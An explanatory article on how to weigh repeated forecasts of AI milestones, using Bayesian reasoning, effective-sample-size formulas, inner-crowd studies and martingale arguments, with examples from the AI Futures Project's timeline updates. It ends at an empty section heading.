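# Are repeated expert forecasts of AI milestones independent evidence?

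## What does it mean for repeated forecasts to be independent?

Forecasts of AI milestones are estimates of when AI systems will reach a defined capability, such as writing software without human help or matching experts at nearly all intellectual work. Academic surveys, forecasting platforms, research groups and AI companies publish them, and most do so repeatedly. As systems improve or fall short of expectations, the same people give new dates for the same milestone, so many of the available forecasts come from a few authors.

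The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is a typical example of a repeated forecast. The group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. Over about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group tentatively plans to publish an update every quarter.

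Suppose a forecaster gives five median dates for one milestone, half a year apart: 2033, 2032, 2030, 2030 and 2029. These could be five pieces of evidence that the milestone is near or five versions of one piece, depending on what the dates have in common and what kind of forecast they are.

### Kinds of forecast and kinds of source

A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Other forecasters fix a deadline and give the probability of arrival before it. A full distribution spreads probability over every possible date, so a reader can work out both of the other figures from it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead gave Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He had lowered these from his model's 70% and nearly 90%, which felt too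 confident. His figures put the median before 2030 but leave a 20% chance that the milestone comes after January 2035 or never. A median alone doesn't show that 20%, so a forecaster can greatly change their view of the late dates without changing the published median. Boero, Smith and Wallis note in *Here Is the News* that the professional forecasters whom the Bank of England surveys on inflation and growth do not always give single figures that match their distributions.

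Sources differ in whether an updated forecast comes from the same people as the one it replaces. Each wave of a survey questions a large sample once, and the next wave may reach other people, so a shift between waves can reflect both changed opinions and a changed sample. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart. A standing panel returns to the same people, at least in principle, but only one of the 48 respondents in the Bank of England's data for 1996 to 2005 answered every time. On a prediction platform such as Metaculus, members change their forecasts whenever they like and the site publishes an aggregate. A scenario author revises both a model and a narrative. Company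 leaders are the hardest to classify because their dates can be plans as much as predictions. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Sam Altman of OpenAI called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an "internal goal".

A change counts as a revision only if both forecasts concern the same event. The standard illustration comes from economics. Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, studied a survey in which fund managers forecast UK inflation for one particular date every month, from two years ahead to one month ahead. These are fixed-event forecasts. A Gallup survey instead asked every month for inflation twelve months ahead. The event changed each time, so no forecast replaced an earlier one.

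The question "Will this milestone arrive within ten years?", asked every year, belongs with the Gallup survey. Suppose a forecaster always thinks the milestone has a 4% chance of arriving in any given year. Their answer to the ten-year question is about 34% this year and, if the milestone has not arrived, 34% again next year. Their probability for a fixed deadline ten years from now falls over that year from 34% to 31%, because only nine years remain. A reader would therefore be mistaken to treat the steady ten-year answers as repeated confirmation of a date. The forecasts' errors also overlap, because two ten-year forecasts made a year apart have nine years of future surprises in common.

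AI forecasts can switch from one event to another with less warning. In the *Q2.5* update, the AI Futures Project specified that its dates assume the fastest technically feasible progress, with no deliberate slowdown, and admitted that its earlier forecasts had been unclear about this. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) headlined a different milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher, and judged that it would likely arrive in 2027. This milestone concerns replacing research staff rather than software engineers, so its date is not a revision of the earlier dates for Automated Coder.

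### Three senses of independence

Writers on AI forecasts often say it is reassuring when "independent" methods agree. Sarma and colleagues call surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power independent, and treat their shared shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal for that reason. In the *Q2.5* update, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of extrapolating to Automated Coder "independently" gave basically the same answer, and this made him somewhat more confident. "Independent" could mean that the forecasts have no causes in common, that their errors are unrelated, or that the forecasts are unrelated once the true answer is given. These conditions are different, and the rules for combining evidence determine which one matters.

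Take a forecaster who says yes or no to whether a milestone will arrive by a deadline, and who is right 80% of the time whichever way things turn out. A "yes" is four times as probable if the milestone will arrive (0.8) as if it will not (0.2), so on hearing it a reader should multiply the odds of arrival by four. If the odds were even, the probability rises to 80%. When a second such forecaster also says "yes", the reader needs the corresponding ratio for the pair:

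P(both say yes, if it will arrive) / P(both say yes, if it will not)

The combined likelihood ratio for the two reports is 4 × 4 = 16 if, within each of the two possible outcomes, knowing one report does not help predict the other. Reports that meet this condition are independent evidence, so the logarithms of their ratios add and each report counts in full. Five such reports multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise an even chance to 99.9%. Five copies of one report raise it only to 80%. Treating the copies as separate reports is double counting, and would wrongly raise the probability from 80% to 99.9%.

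This condition neither requires an absence of shared causes nor follows from one. The readings of two thermometers in one room can meet it even though they share a cause, the temperature, and they would be useless if they did not. Reports with no shared cause can also fail it. Suppose that a milestone needs only two unrelated breakthroughs, one in chips and one in algorithms, each with an even chance. One expert knows only about the chips and another only about the algorithms, and both report success. The milestone began with odds of one to three, and each report, taken alone, multiplies the odds by three. Multiplying twice gives a probability of 75%, which is too low, because the two successes together make the milestone certain.

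Unrelated errors come closer to independence, but they still fall short if they are unrelated only across the overall record. Suppose two forecasters are each right 80% of the time, as before, on a set of milestones of which half arrive by their deadlines. Both are wrong together in 4% of cases, exactly what chance would produce (0.2 × 0.2), so their mistakes look unrelated. But suppose they are both wrong on 7% of the milestones that arrive and 1% of those that do not, because they tend to miss the same arrivals. A double "yes" then multiplies the odds of arrival by 67, and a double "no" multiplies the odds against by less than 9, where the simple rule gives 16 for both. A reader can apply the simple rule only when the errors are unrelated both among the milestones that arrive and among those that do not.

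By that standard, Kokotajlo's three methods are partly independent at best. He chose the inputs for all three, and all three fed into the same model of AI progress. He partly deferred to colleagues on how much AI assistance is speeding up programmers. However, he set his inputs without working out what answers they would give, which rules out one way the answers could have converged.

Successive forecasts by one person have even more in common, because they come from the same judgement, usually the same model, and often the same data. Several of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's reasons for revising their forecasts early in 2026 came from one statistic, the METR time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a fitted curve gives the system a stated chance of success, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier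 AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system works on its own. If the time horizon is a misleading guide to how soon AI will take over software work, every forecast date based on it will be wrong in the same direction.

### Forecasts and revisions

Bakhshi and colleagues write the current forecast of a fixed event as the first forecast plus all the revisions since. For the forecaster with five medians, the sum is 2033 − 1 − 2 + 0 − 1 = 2029. Successive forecasts nearly always correlate strongly because each one is the previous forecast plus one revision.

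How strongly successive forecasts are correlated depends on the size of the revisions. Suppose that, across many milestones, the first forecast and each of the four later revisions have the same variance and are uncorrelated with one another. The fourth forecast is then the sum of the first forecast and three revisions, and the fifth adds one more revision. The correlation between the fourth and fifth forecasts is √(4/5), or about 0.89, even though the revisions are uncorrelated. In practice, first forecasts probably vary far more across milestones than revisions do, which makes the correlation closer to 1.

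A forecaster's successive forecasts are almost bound to be highly correlated, so we can learn very little from the correlation about how the forecaster handles news. Boero and colleagues, following the economist William Nordhaus, note that recent forecasts explain the current one well, so the change is more interesting. Revisions can be positively correlated if the forecaster takes in news gradually, negatively correlated if the forecaster overshoots and then corrects, or uncorrelated.

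However, forecasts are not independent evidence just because their revisions are uncorrelated. The fifth median already includes the four revisions, so counting the earlier medians as well would count most of its information again. The forecasts' errors also overlap, because any surprise after the fifth forecast becomes part of the error in all five.

### The effective number of forecasts

How much n overlapping forecasts are worth has a simple answer under simple assumptions. Let each forecast equal the true date plus an error. The errors centre on zero, all have the same variance σ², and every pair of them correlates at r. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

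(nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of k forecasts with uncorrelated errors has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number, the count of independent forecasts that would be as informative as the correlated set:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of forecasts, k, falls from n when r = 0 to 1 when r = 1. For five forecasts at r = 0.8, k is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. If one forecast typically misses by three years, the average of these five misses by about 2.7 years, compared with 1.3 for five independent forecasts. Adding more forecasts helps little, because k approaches 1/r as n grows and never exceeds it.

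| Correlation of errors (r) | 5 forecasts | 20 forecasts | 100 forecasts | Limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The ceiling exists because averaging removes only what differs between forecasts. Boero and colleagues use a decomposition by the economists Antony Davies and Kajal Lahiri that divides a forecaster's error into a personal bias, the effect of shocks that hit everyone after the forecast, and an idiosyncratic remainder. Averaging over many people shrinks the remainder but not the effect of the shocks. If the forecasts all come from one person, averaging doesn't reduce the personal bias either.

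The r in the formula is the correlation between forecasters' errors, which can be far from the correlation between their forecasts. Suppose the true dates of a set of milestones vary with a standard deviation of ten years, and two forecasters make unrelated errors with a standard deviation of three years. Their forecasts still correlate at about 0.92, because both follow the true dates. Putting 0.92 into the formula would wrongly treat these two accurate forecasters as barely better than one. Estimating r properly requires many milestones whose true dates are known, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. Any value of r for the larger AI milestones is therefore a judgement, and the table is most useful for seeing how much the result depends on it.

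The formula also assumes equal accuracy, equal correlation between all pairs, and a simple average. A group of people who answer the same question on the same day may roughly satisfy these assumptions, though some will share more sources than others. One person's sequence of forecasts fits them badly. Bakhshi and colleagues show that if forecasters use their information well, the variance of their errors falls as the event approaches, so later forecasts should be better. Neighbouring forecasts also overlap more than distant ones. The figure of 1.2 is therefore a rough guide to how much independent evidence the five medians provide, and weighting them equally is a poor way to combine them. The average of the five dates falls late in 2030, more than a year after the forecaster's current median, because it includes 2033. The forecaster abandoned that date a year and a half before the newest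 forecast, which already takes into account the evidence for abandoning it.

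## Does a revised forecast add evidence to the one it replaces?

A reader who knows a forecaster's latest forecast learns nothing more about the milestone from the earlier ones if three conditions hold. The forecaster must still have the information behind the earlier forecasts, either in memory or on file. They must weigh the old and new information correctly. They must also report the probability they arrive at, without adjusting it to look consistent or to please an audience.

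In symbols, let A be the arrival of the milestone by a fixed deadline. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be successive probabilities from a forecaster who began with the same prior as the reader, the prior being the probability before any of the evidence came in. Then

P(A | r₁, r₂, r₃) = P(A | r₃) = r₃

The reader adopts the forecaster's latest figure. The revision from r₂ to r₃ adds only the new evidence, if any, that the forecaster learned between the two forecasts.

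The conference abstract *Some puzzles concerning the credences of others* (2020) describes a similar case, in which three people start from the same probabilities and all know it. Alice tells Bob her current opinion. Bob combines it with his own evidence and tells Cecil his conclusion. Alice then tells Cecil her opinion directly. Cecil shouldn't change his probabilities in response, because Alice's evidence has already reached him through Bob, and the abstract calls her report "outdated". A forecaster's January figure is like Alice's opinion, and the July figure that builds on it is like Bob's.

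### Counting the same news three times

Suppose that the reader and the forecaster both start at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. The forecaster then reports 30%, 45% and 60%.

| Report | Probability | Odds | Odds relative to the prior | Odds relative to the previous report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | 0.25 | – | – |
| First | 30% | 0.43 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Second | 45% | 0.82 | 3.27 | 1.91 |
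| Third | 60% | 1.50 | 6.00 | 1.83 |

A reader who treats the three reports as independent evidence multiplies the prior odds by 1.71, 3.27 and 6, and gets odds of 8.4, or a probability of about 89%. Yet the forecaster, who has seen all the evidence, thinks the probability is 60%. The reader would also get 60% (odds of 1.5) by multiplying the prior odds only by the factor by which each report changed the previous odds (1.71, 1.91 and 1.83).

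The extra 29 percentage points come entirely from counting the same news more than once. The first batch of news, which multiplies the odds by 1.71, is part of all three reports, and the second, which multiplies them by 1.91, is part of two. The mistaken calculation therefore uses 1.71 three times, 1.91 twice and 1.83 once, and multiplies the odds by 34 when the evidence supports a factor of 6. The same reader would have arrived at 60% if the forecaster had published only the final forecast.

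In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". In their model, a person's influence on people with this bias depends on how well connected that person is, as well as how accurate. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who publishes every quarter would gain influence over readers with this bias at the expense of an equally good forecaster who publishes once a year.

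Many readers have evidence of their own and can't simply adopt the forecaster's 60%. If a reader's evidence is independent of the forecaster's and doubles the odds, the reader should multiply the prior odds by 2 for their own evidence and by 6, once, for the forecaster's. That gives odds of 3, or 75%. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) defends a similar multiplying rule as a useful shortcut. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the odds each person reports, with no allowance for a shared prior. Two people who had learned nothing and were both still at 20% would then both drop to 6%. Easwaran and colleagues accept that the rule needs modifying when people share background knowledge, and one way to do that is to measure each report against the shared prior, as in the table.

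The reader may also have seen some of the forecaster's news already. Suppose the last step, the factor of 1.83, came from a published benchmark result that the reader had already taken into account. Multiplying by 6 would count that result twice. If the reader and the forecaster weigh it the same way, the reader should leave out that factor and multiply by 3.27. The reader can do this only if the forecaster gives reasons for each revision, so a revision with stated reasons is more useful than a bare number.

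### When the forecaster's judgement is noisy

People often give different answers to the same question on different days, even when they have learned nothing in between. Part of each answer is then random error, and averaging in an earlier answer can help cancel the error in a later one. Psychologists have measured this by asking people to guess twice and averaging the guesses. Most of these studies compare the average with the first guess. For revised forecasts, the comparison with the second guess is more relevant, because it shows whether including the earlier forecast improves on using the latest one alone.

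Vul and Pashler ran the best-known experiment in 2008. They asked participants eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. One group of 255 people guessed again immediately, and another 173 did so three weeks later. In both groups, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. In *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with 471 psychology students in the immediate condition and 140 in the delayed one. They registered their analysis plan in advance, and averaging helped again in both conditions.

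The evidence that the three-week delay helps is weaker. Vul and Pashler found that it increased the gain over the first guess, which fits the idea that the errors become less alike over time. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) suggest that people forget their first answer and the knowledge they used to reach it. But in Steegen and colleagues' replication, the gain over the first guess was almost the same with and without the delay. The delay did increase the gain over the second guess, but they had not planned that comparison, and the difference was not statistically significant in Vul and Pashler's data.

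van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, had far more data. A Dutch casino chain ran a competition in each of three years in which visitors guessed the number of objects in a large transparent container, for a prize of €100,000. The competitions produced about 1.2 million guesses, and around 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. This is closer to forecasting than the laboratory studies are, because players could look at the container again and talk to one another between guesses. Their second guesses were in fact better than their first, but the average of the two was better still.

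| Study | Average's error compared with first guess | Average's error compared with second guess |
|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 8% lower | 20% lower |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 18% lower | 27% lower |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 8% lower | 12% lower |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 10% lower | 21% lower |
| van Dolder and van den Assem, three competitions | 14–21% lower | about 10% lower |

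All these figures are reductions in mean squared error, the average squared distance from the right answer. The casino figures use a logarithmic scale because a few guesses were enormous.

The casino data also suggest that delay helps. The correlation between a player's first two guesses was above 0.8 when the player entered them together and about 0.5 when several weeks separated them. Compared with the typical error of the two guesses, averaging them reduced squared error by 16–18% when the player entered them together and by about 30% when the gap exceeded five weeks. Players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

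Averaging a person's guess with someone else's improves accuracy more than averaging it with a second guess of their own. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. About half of the students estimated every date again, and averaging their two answers improved accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points over the first answer. The others had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and give a new one, which raised the gain to 4.1 points. Averaging a student's first answer with a randomly chosen student's answer gave a gain of 7.1 points. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* reports that psychologists still dispute how to measure the gain from averaging one person's guesses and how robust it is.

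Asking one person many times helps only up to a limit, because the person's own bias remains. Van Dolder and van den Assem show that an unlimited number of guesses from one person is worth one guess each from 1 + σ²/τ² different people, where τ² is the variance of personal bias across people and σ² is the variance of the random noise in each guess. After they removed the effect of learning, τ² was about twice σ², so the limit was about 1.5 people. It would have stayed below two even if each person had waited long enough between guesses for the correlation to reach its minimum. This limit is the 1/r ceiling on the effective number of forecasts, where r = τ²/(τ² + σ²), or about two-thirds.

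### How much weight an older forecast deserves

Most of these participants had received no information between their guesses. A forecaster who revises a date after six months usually has, and this makes the older forecast less useful. Suppose that each published date equals the date that the evidence supports plus noise with variance s², and that the noise in one forecast is unrelated to the noise in the next. News between the two forecasts moves the supported date by an unpredictable amount with variance v². The new forecast misses the currently supported date only by its own noise, so its error has variance s². The old forecast misses it by its noise and by all the news since, so its error has variance s² + v². Weighting each forecast by the inverse of its variance gives the older one a share of

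s² / (2s² + v²)

With no news, the older forecast should get half the weight, as in a simple average. It should get a third if the news and the noise are typically the same size, and one eleventh if news typically moves the date three times as far as noise does. For a forecaster who said 2032 and now says 2030, a weight of one third puts the combined date eight months after the new forecast, and a weight of one eleventh puts it about two months after.

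The formula assumes that the forecaster works out each date from scratch. Many forecasters instead adjust their last figure for the news, which carries any noise in the old figure into the new one. If they adjust correctly, the old forecast gets no weight, because averaging the two can't remove noise that both contain.

People who adjust an old estimate also choose the new one differently from people who guess afresh. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, explain the difference with an imaginary person whose guesses vary around the right answer, 55%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and whose first guess is 62%. If her second guess comes from the same spread around 55%, the average of the two has a 64% chance of being better than her first guess. If she starts from 62% and picks a direction at random, the chance is 44%. In nine experiments with 8,465 participants,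 on questions that included basketball results and stock prices, they asked some people to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. This reduced the benefit of averaging, and sometimes eliminated or reversed it, on questions whose right answers were not extreme, which were most of them. Someone revising a published AI forecast usually also decides whether the old figure was too high or too low, though news normally gives them a reason for the decision.

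Practice with feedback can also remove the benefit of averaging one person's estimates. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people estimated how many asterisks had appeared on a screen for two seconds. Without training, averaging a person's own estimates improved accuracy. After 12 practice rounds with corrections, the squared error of first guesses fell by about four-fifths, and each person's answers varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, though averaging across people still did. Forecasters of the larger AI milestones have had almost no feedback of this kind, so their subject expertise does not guarantee consistent estimates.

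The latest published AI forecast should normally get most of the weight. An older one deserves noticeable weight if the forecaster starts afresh each time, little has happened since, and the predicted dates fluctuate for no stated reason. Older survey results also deserve noticeable weight if each wave questions different people, because the new respondents never had the old respondents' information. If another competent forecaster has answered the question, a reader will probably gain more from consulting that person than from averaging one forecaster's old and new answers.

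### When the forecaster underreacts

Some forecasters revise too little when news arrives and catch up later. Suppose the forecaster in the example moves only half as far as the evidence supports, measured in log odds. The last revision, from 45% to 60%, multiplied the odds by 1.83. A full response would have multiplied them by 1.83 again, to 2.75, which is a probability of 73%. The forecaster will probably make up some of the difference next time, so one upward revision tends to follow another.

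A reader who knows that the forecaster underreacts should adjust past the latest forecast of 60%, to 73%. The older forecast is informative because it shows how far the forecaster has just moved. If the forecaster's judgement is noisy instead, the reader should adjust the other way, back towards the older forecast. The same correction as for underreaction applies to a forecaster who privately thinks 73% but publishes 60% to avoid an embarrassing jump, although in that case the premise that fails is the third, honest reporting.

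Before extrapolating, a reader needs evidence that the forecaster underreacts. Three rises in a row are weak evidence, because three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go up or down. Economists test for underreaction by checking whether past revisions predict later ones across many forecasts. Without such a result for this forecaster or very similar ones, the published 60% is the better estimate.

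### When the milestone changes

Some forecasts change because the milestone's definition or the forecast's assumptions have changed. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 45% chance of arriving by a deadline, and next time gives 60% on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The forecaster may not have changed their mind. If they think there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule out arrival by the deadline, the two figures agree, since 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. A reader who multiplied the odds by 1.83 to match the new figure would be responding only to the added assumption. The AI Futures Project has clarified that its dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so anyone who compares them with its earlier dates could make this mistake.

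Sometimes the new milestone is strictly harder, so reaching it means the old one has been reached too. The new probability is then a minimum for the old milestone by the same deadline. If a forecaster gave the easier milestone 60% in January and gives the harder one 45% in July, their probability for the easier one may have risen, fallen or stayed the same, but it must be at least 45%. January's 60% remains their latest forecast of the easier milestone until they update it, so a reader has to account for six months of news separately. The forecaster can avoid this problem by forecasting both milestones on the day of the change.

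### When the revision corrects a mistake

A forecaster can also change a date without learning anything new about AI progress. They may find a programming error in their model, or notice that it counted one source of progress twice. Such a model correction changes what the forecaster concludes from the same evidence, whereas news is information about the world that the forecaster didn't have before.

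A reader who relied on the old figure should adopt the new one, whether it is a fresh attempt or corrects a mistake. If it corrects a mistake, the old figure should get no weight. Averaging two honest attempts can cancel some of their noise, but averaging a faulty calculation with its corrected version puts half the error back. Finding one mistake also makes it more likely that the model contains others, so a reader may reasonably trust even the corrected figure a little less than they had trusted the original.

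The distinction between news and corrections matters most when a reader follows several forecasters. News gives every forecaster who didn't already know it a reason to update, whereas a correction affects only those who used the same faulty model. Many revisions combine the two, and the forecaster can separate them by running the corrected model on the old data. Suppose the published forecast was 45%, the corrected model gives 55% on the same data, and new data then raise it to 60%. The odds rise by a factor of 1.83, which is the product of 1.49 from the correction and 1.23 from the news. A second forecaster who had not seen the new data should consider raising their own odds by a factor of about 1.23, and should ignore the 1.49 unless their model contains the same mistake.

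## Should a good forecaster's revisions be unpredictable?

A forecaster who underreacts to news makes predictable revisions, because part of the response is still to come. If a forecaster responds fully to each piece of news, their possible next revisions, weighted by their probabilities, should average zero. Mathematicians call such a sequence of forecasts a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything known now, is its present value. For many forecasts of AI milestones, it is still possible to guess whether a good forecaster will next move up or down, although some writers conclude that it shouldn't be.

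### The martingale property

Let X equal 1 if a milestone arrives by a fixed deadline and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's probability at time t, written pₜ, is the expected value of X given Fₜ, which stands for everything the forecaster knows at that time. According to the law of iterated expectations, what people expect to estimate once they know more is what they estimate now. Therefore

E[pₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = E[ E[X | Fₜ₊₁] | Fₜ ]

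= E[X | Fₜ] = pₜ

The proof assumes that the forecaster still has and uses their earlier information, as does the advice to rely on a forecaster's latest figure. Comments on *Your future self's credences should be unpredictable to you* give two cases where this assumption fails. A person about to enter a brainwashing machine that will make them believe the moon is made of cheese has no reason to believe it today. A person who will forget a new password by next week still knows it now.

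Revisions also need to be unpredictable only from what the forecaster knows. A reader who sees a benchmark result before the forecaster does may well predict the next revision, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. The philosopher Kevin Dorst denies that rational people must meet even this requirement. He applies his argument to political polarisation, and *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard view against him.

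Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains informally that a high chance of seeing weak evidence for a belief must be balanced by a small chance of seeing strong evidence against it. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance and is waiting for a benchmark result. They see an 80% chance of a good result, which would raise their forecast to 65%. A bad result must then lower it to 40%, because an 80% chance of gaining 5 points balances a 20% chance of losing 20. If they would stay at 60% after a bad result, their expected forecast would be 64%, so they should already forecast 64%.

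If a forecaster's next revision averages zero given everything the forecaster already knows, successive revisions are uncorrelated. The forecaster already knows the last revision, so the next one averages zero whether the last was a rise or a fall. The revisions are not independent, though, because one can limit the size of the next. After a jump from 50% to 95%, a forecast can rise by at most 5 more percentage points, while after a drop from 50% to 5% it can rise by up to 95.

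A rise also doesn't have to be as likely as a fall. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) imagines someone who is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and is about to open a newspaper with the result. They have a 99% chance of moving up by one point and a 1% chance of moving down by 99, so the expected change is zero. *Martingale Score* (2025) and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which use this property to test language models, both say that the direction of an update should be unpredictable. That wording is wrong, but it doesn't affect their tests, which measure the average change.

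### Steady movement without error

Gregory Lewis argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that good forecasts commonly drift in one direction, partly because forecasters usually favour one answer already and expect to learn more. In January 2022, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Anyone who agreed should have expected most later news, such as opinion polls, to favour him too. Lewis supposes that a favourable item raises the forecast to 63% and an unfavourable one lowers it to 54%. The fall is twice the size of the rise, so the average of the possible new forecasts stays at 60% only if favourable news is twice as likely. The forecaster then has a two-thirds chance of revising upwards next time, but that is no reason to raise the forecast today.

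Forecasts on questions with a deadline drift for a simpler reason, which is that time runs out. The blogger Scott Alexander was puzzled that a Metaculus forecast about a war fell almost every day. He reasoned that if a share price did that, investors would notice the pattern and sell early. The post *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* took up his puzzle, and a reader replied in a comment with the example of a ten-sided die.

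Someone rolls a die numbered 0 to 9 once a day for ten days, and the question is whether at least one zero will come up. Each roll has a 90% chance of not being a zero, so with n rolls left and no zero yet, the probability of at least one zero is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Rolls without a zero | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a zero by day ten | 65% | 61% | 57% | 52% | 47% | 41% | 34% | 27% | 19% | 10% | 0% |

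The first roll has a 90% chance of lowering the forecast by 3.9 points and a 10% chance of raising it by 34.9 points, to certainty. The expected rise and fall cancel exactly, as they do on every later day. Yet in 35% of such games the forecast falls ten times in a row. Someone who saw five falls and cut the forecast to 0% because of the trend would be badly wrong, because a zero still comes up in 41% of the games that get that far.

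Trends are also more common among forecasts whose outcome the reader already knows. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, from Bayesian Spectacles, gives an example in which two rival hypotheses start at 50% each. After the evidence comes in, the expected probability of a hypothesis is 60% if it is true and 40% if it is false, so the average is still 50%. Similarly, if a reader looks back only at AI milestones that have arrived, good forecasts of them will have risen on average, and that rise alone doesn't show that the forecasters were too cautious.

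### Dates and log odds

Many AI forecasts give a median date, and the expected change in a good forecaster's median is not always zero. Suppose a milestone has a constant 5% chance of arriving in any year. The chance that it has not arrived after n years is 0.95ⁿ, which reaches one half when n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5 years. At the start of 2027, the median date is therefore mid-2040. If 2027 passes without the milestone, the yearly chance is still 5%, so the median wait is still 13.5 years and the median date moves to mid-2041.

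Each year that passes without the milestone moves the median one year later, and there is a 60% chance of ten such years in a row. If that happens, by the start of 2037 this forecaster will have moved the median ten times, to mid-2050, without making an error. A reader who saw only the published dates would think the forecaster was persistently overoptimistic.

Early arrivals only partly offset this drift. After one year there is a 95% chance that the median date is 14.5 years from the starting point and a 5% chance that the milestone has already arrived, on average about half a year in. The expected value of the median is therefore 0.95 × 14.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 13.8 years, up from 13.5. The mean date starts 19.5 years away, and the same calculation gives 0.95 × 20.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 19.5, so it is not expected to move. The law of iterated expectations applies to the mean date, as it does to a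 probability, because the mean is an expected value and the median is not.

*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) shows that averages calculated from such forecasts are martingales as long as they are well defined. The mean date of an AI milestone often isn't well defined, because it has no finite value if the forecaster thinks the milestone might never arrive. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, avoid this problem by fixing a threshold, such as the median of the first forecast, and following the probability that the outcome falls below it. In the example, the probability of arrival by mid-2040 starts at 50%. It falls to 47.4% after an uneventful year, which balances the 5% chance that it would have jumped to 100%.

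Log odds are convenient for adding up evidence, but even a perfect forecaster's log odds can change predictably. Suppose a forecaster at 80% has a two-thirds chance of moving to 90% and a one-third chance of moving to 60%. The expected probability is still 80%, but the natural logarithm of the odds starts at 1.39 and has an expected next value of 1.60. A formula in a comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* implies that, when forecasts change continuously, log odds tend to move away from zero, the value for an even chance. A test for predictable revisions should therefore use probabilities, because predictable changes in log odds may wrongly count against a perfect forecaster.

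### Runs of earlier dates

When a year passes without the milestone arriving, the shift in a forecaster's median date depends on whether the yearly chance of arrival is rising or falling. The three cases below assume that the forecaster learns nothing else during the year.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Median at the start of 2027 | Median at the start of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising: arrival is equally likely on any day until the end of 2046 | Start of 2037 | Mid-2037 |
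| Constant at 5% | Mid-2040 | Mid-2041 |
| Falling: the chance of no arrival within n years is 10/(10 + n) | Start of 2037 | Start of 2039 |

The median moves later in every case. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* proves in general that, without other news, the probability of an event by a fixed date cannot rise while the event has not happened. Each date that passes drops out of the distribution, and its share of the probability goes to the remaining dates.

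Elapsed time can therefore explain a run of postponements but not a run of earlier dates. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median for Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. The three months that had passed would alone have pushed both dates slightly later, so the whole change, and a little more, must have come from news, corrections or noise in their judgement. Even an unchanged date can hide a revision. If the forecaster with the constant 5% chance still says mid-2040 after a year without the milestone, they now expect it sooner than their earlier assumptions would imply.

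A forecaster can move a date earlier several times without having made an error, if a setback they thought possible does not happen. A comment on Carlsmith's essay describes someone who expects AI progress to stall before it reaches human level, and who grows more worried each year that it doesn't. Suppose that progress has a 10% chance of stalling each year, and that the milestone arrives at the start of 2035 if progress never stalls and in 2055 if it does. At the start of 2027, the probability of the 2035 date is 0.9⁸, or 43%. It rises to 48% after one year without a stall and 53% after two, so the expected date moves earlier each time.

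The mean date starts in 2046 and moves one to two years earlier after each good year. A stall in the first year would have moved it almost nine years later. This explanation applies only to a forecaster who thought a stall was possible and would have moved the date that much if one happened. A reader can check whether the forecaster said so before the run began.

### Expecting to be alarmed later

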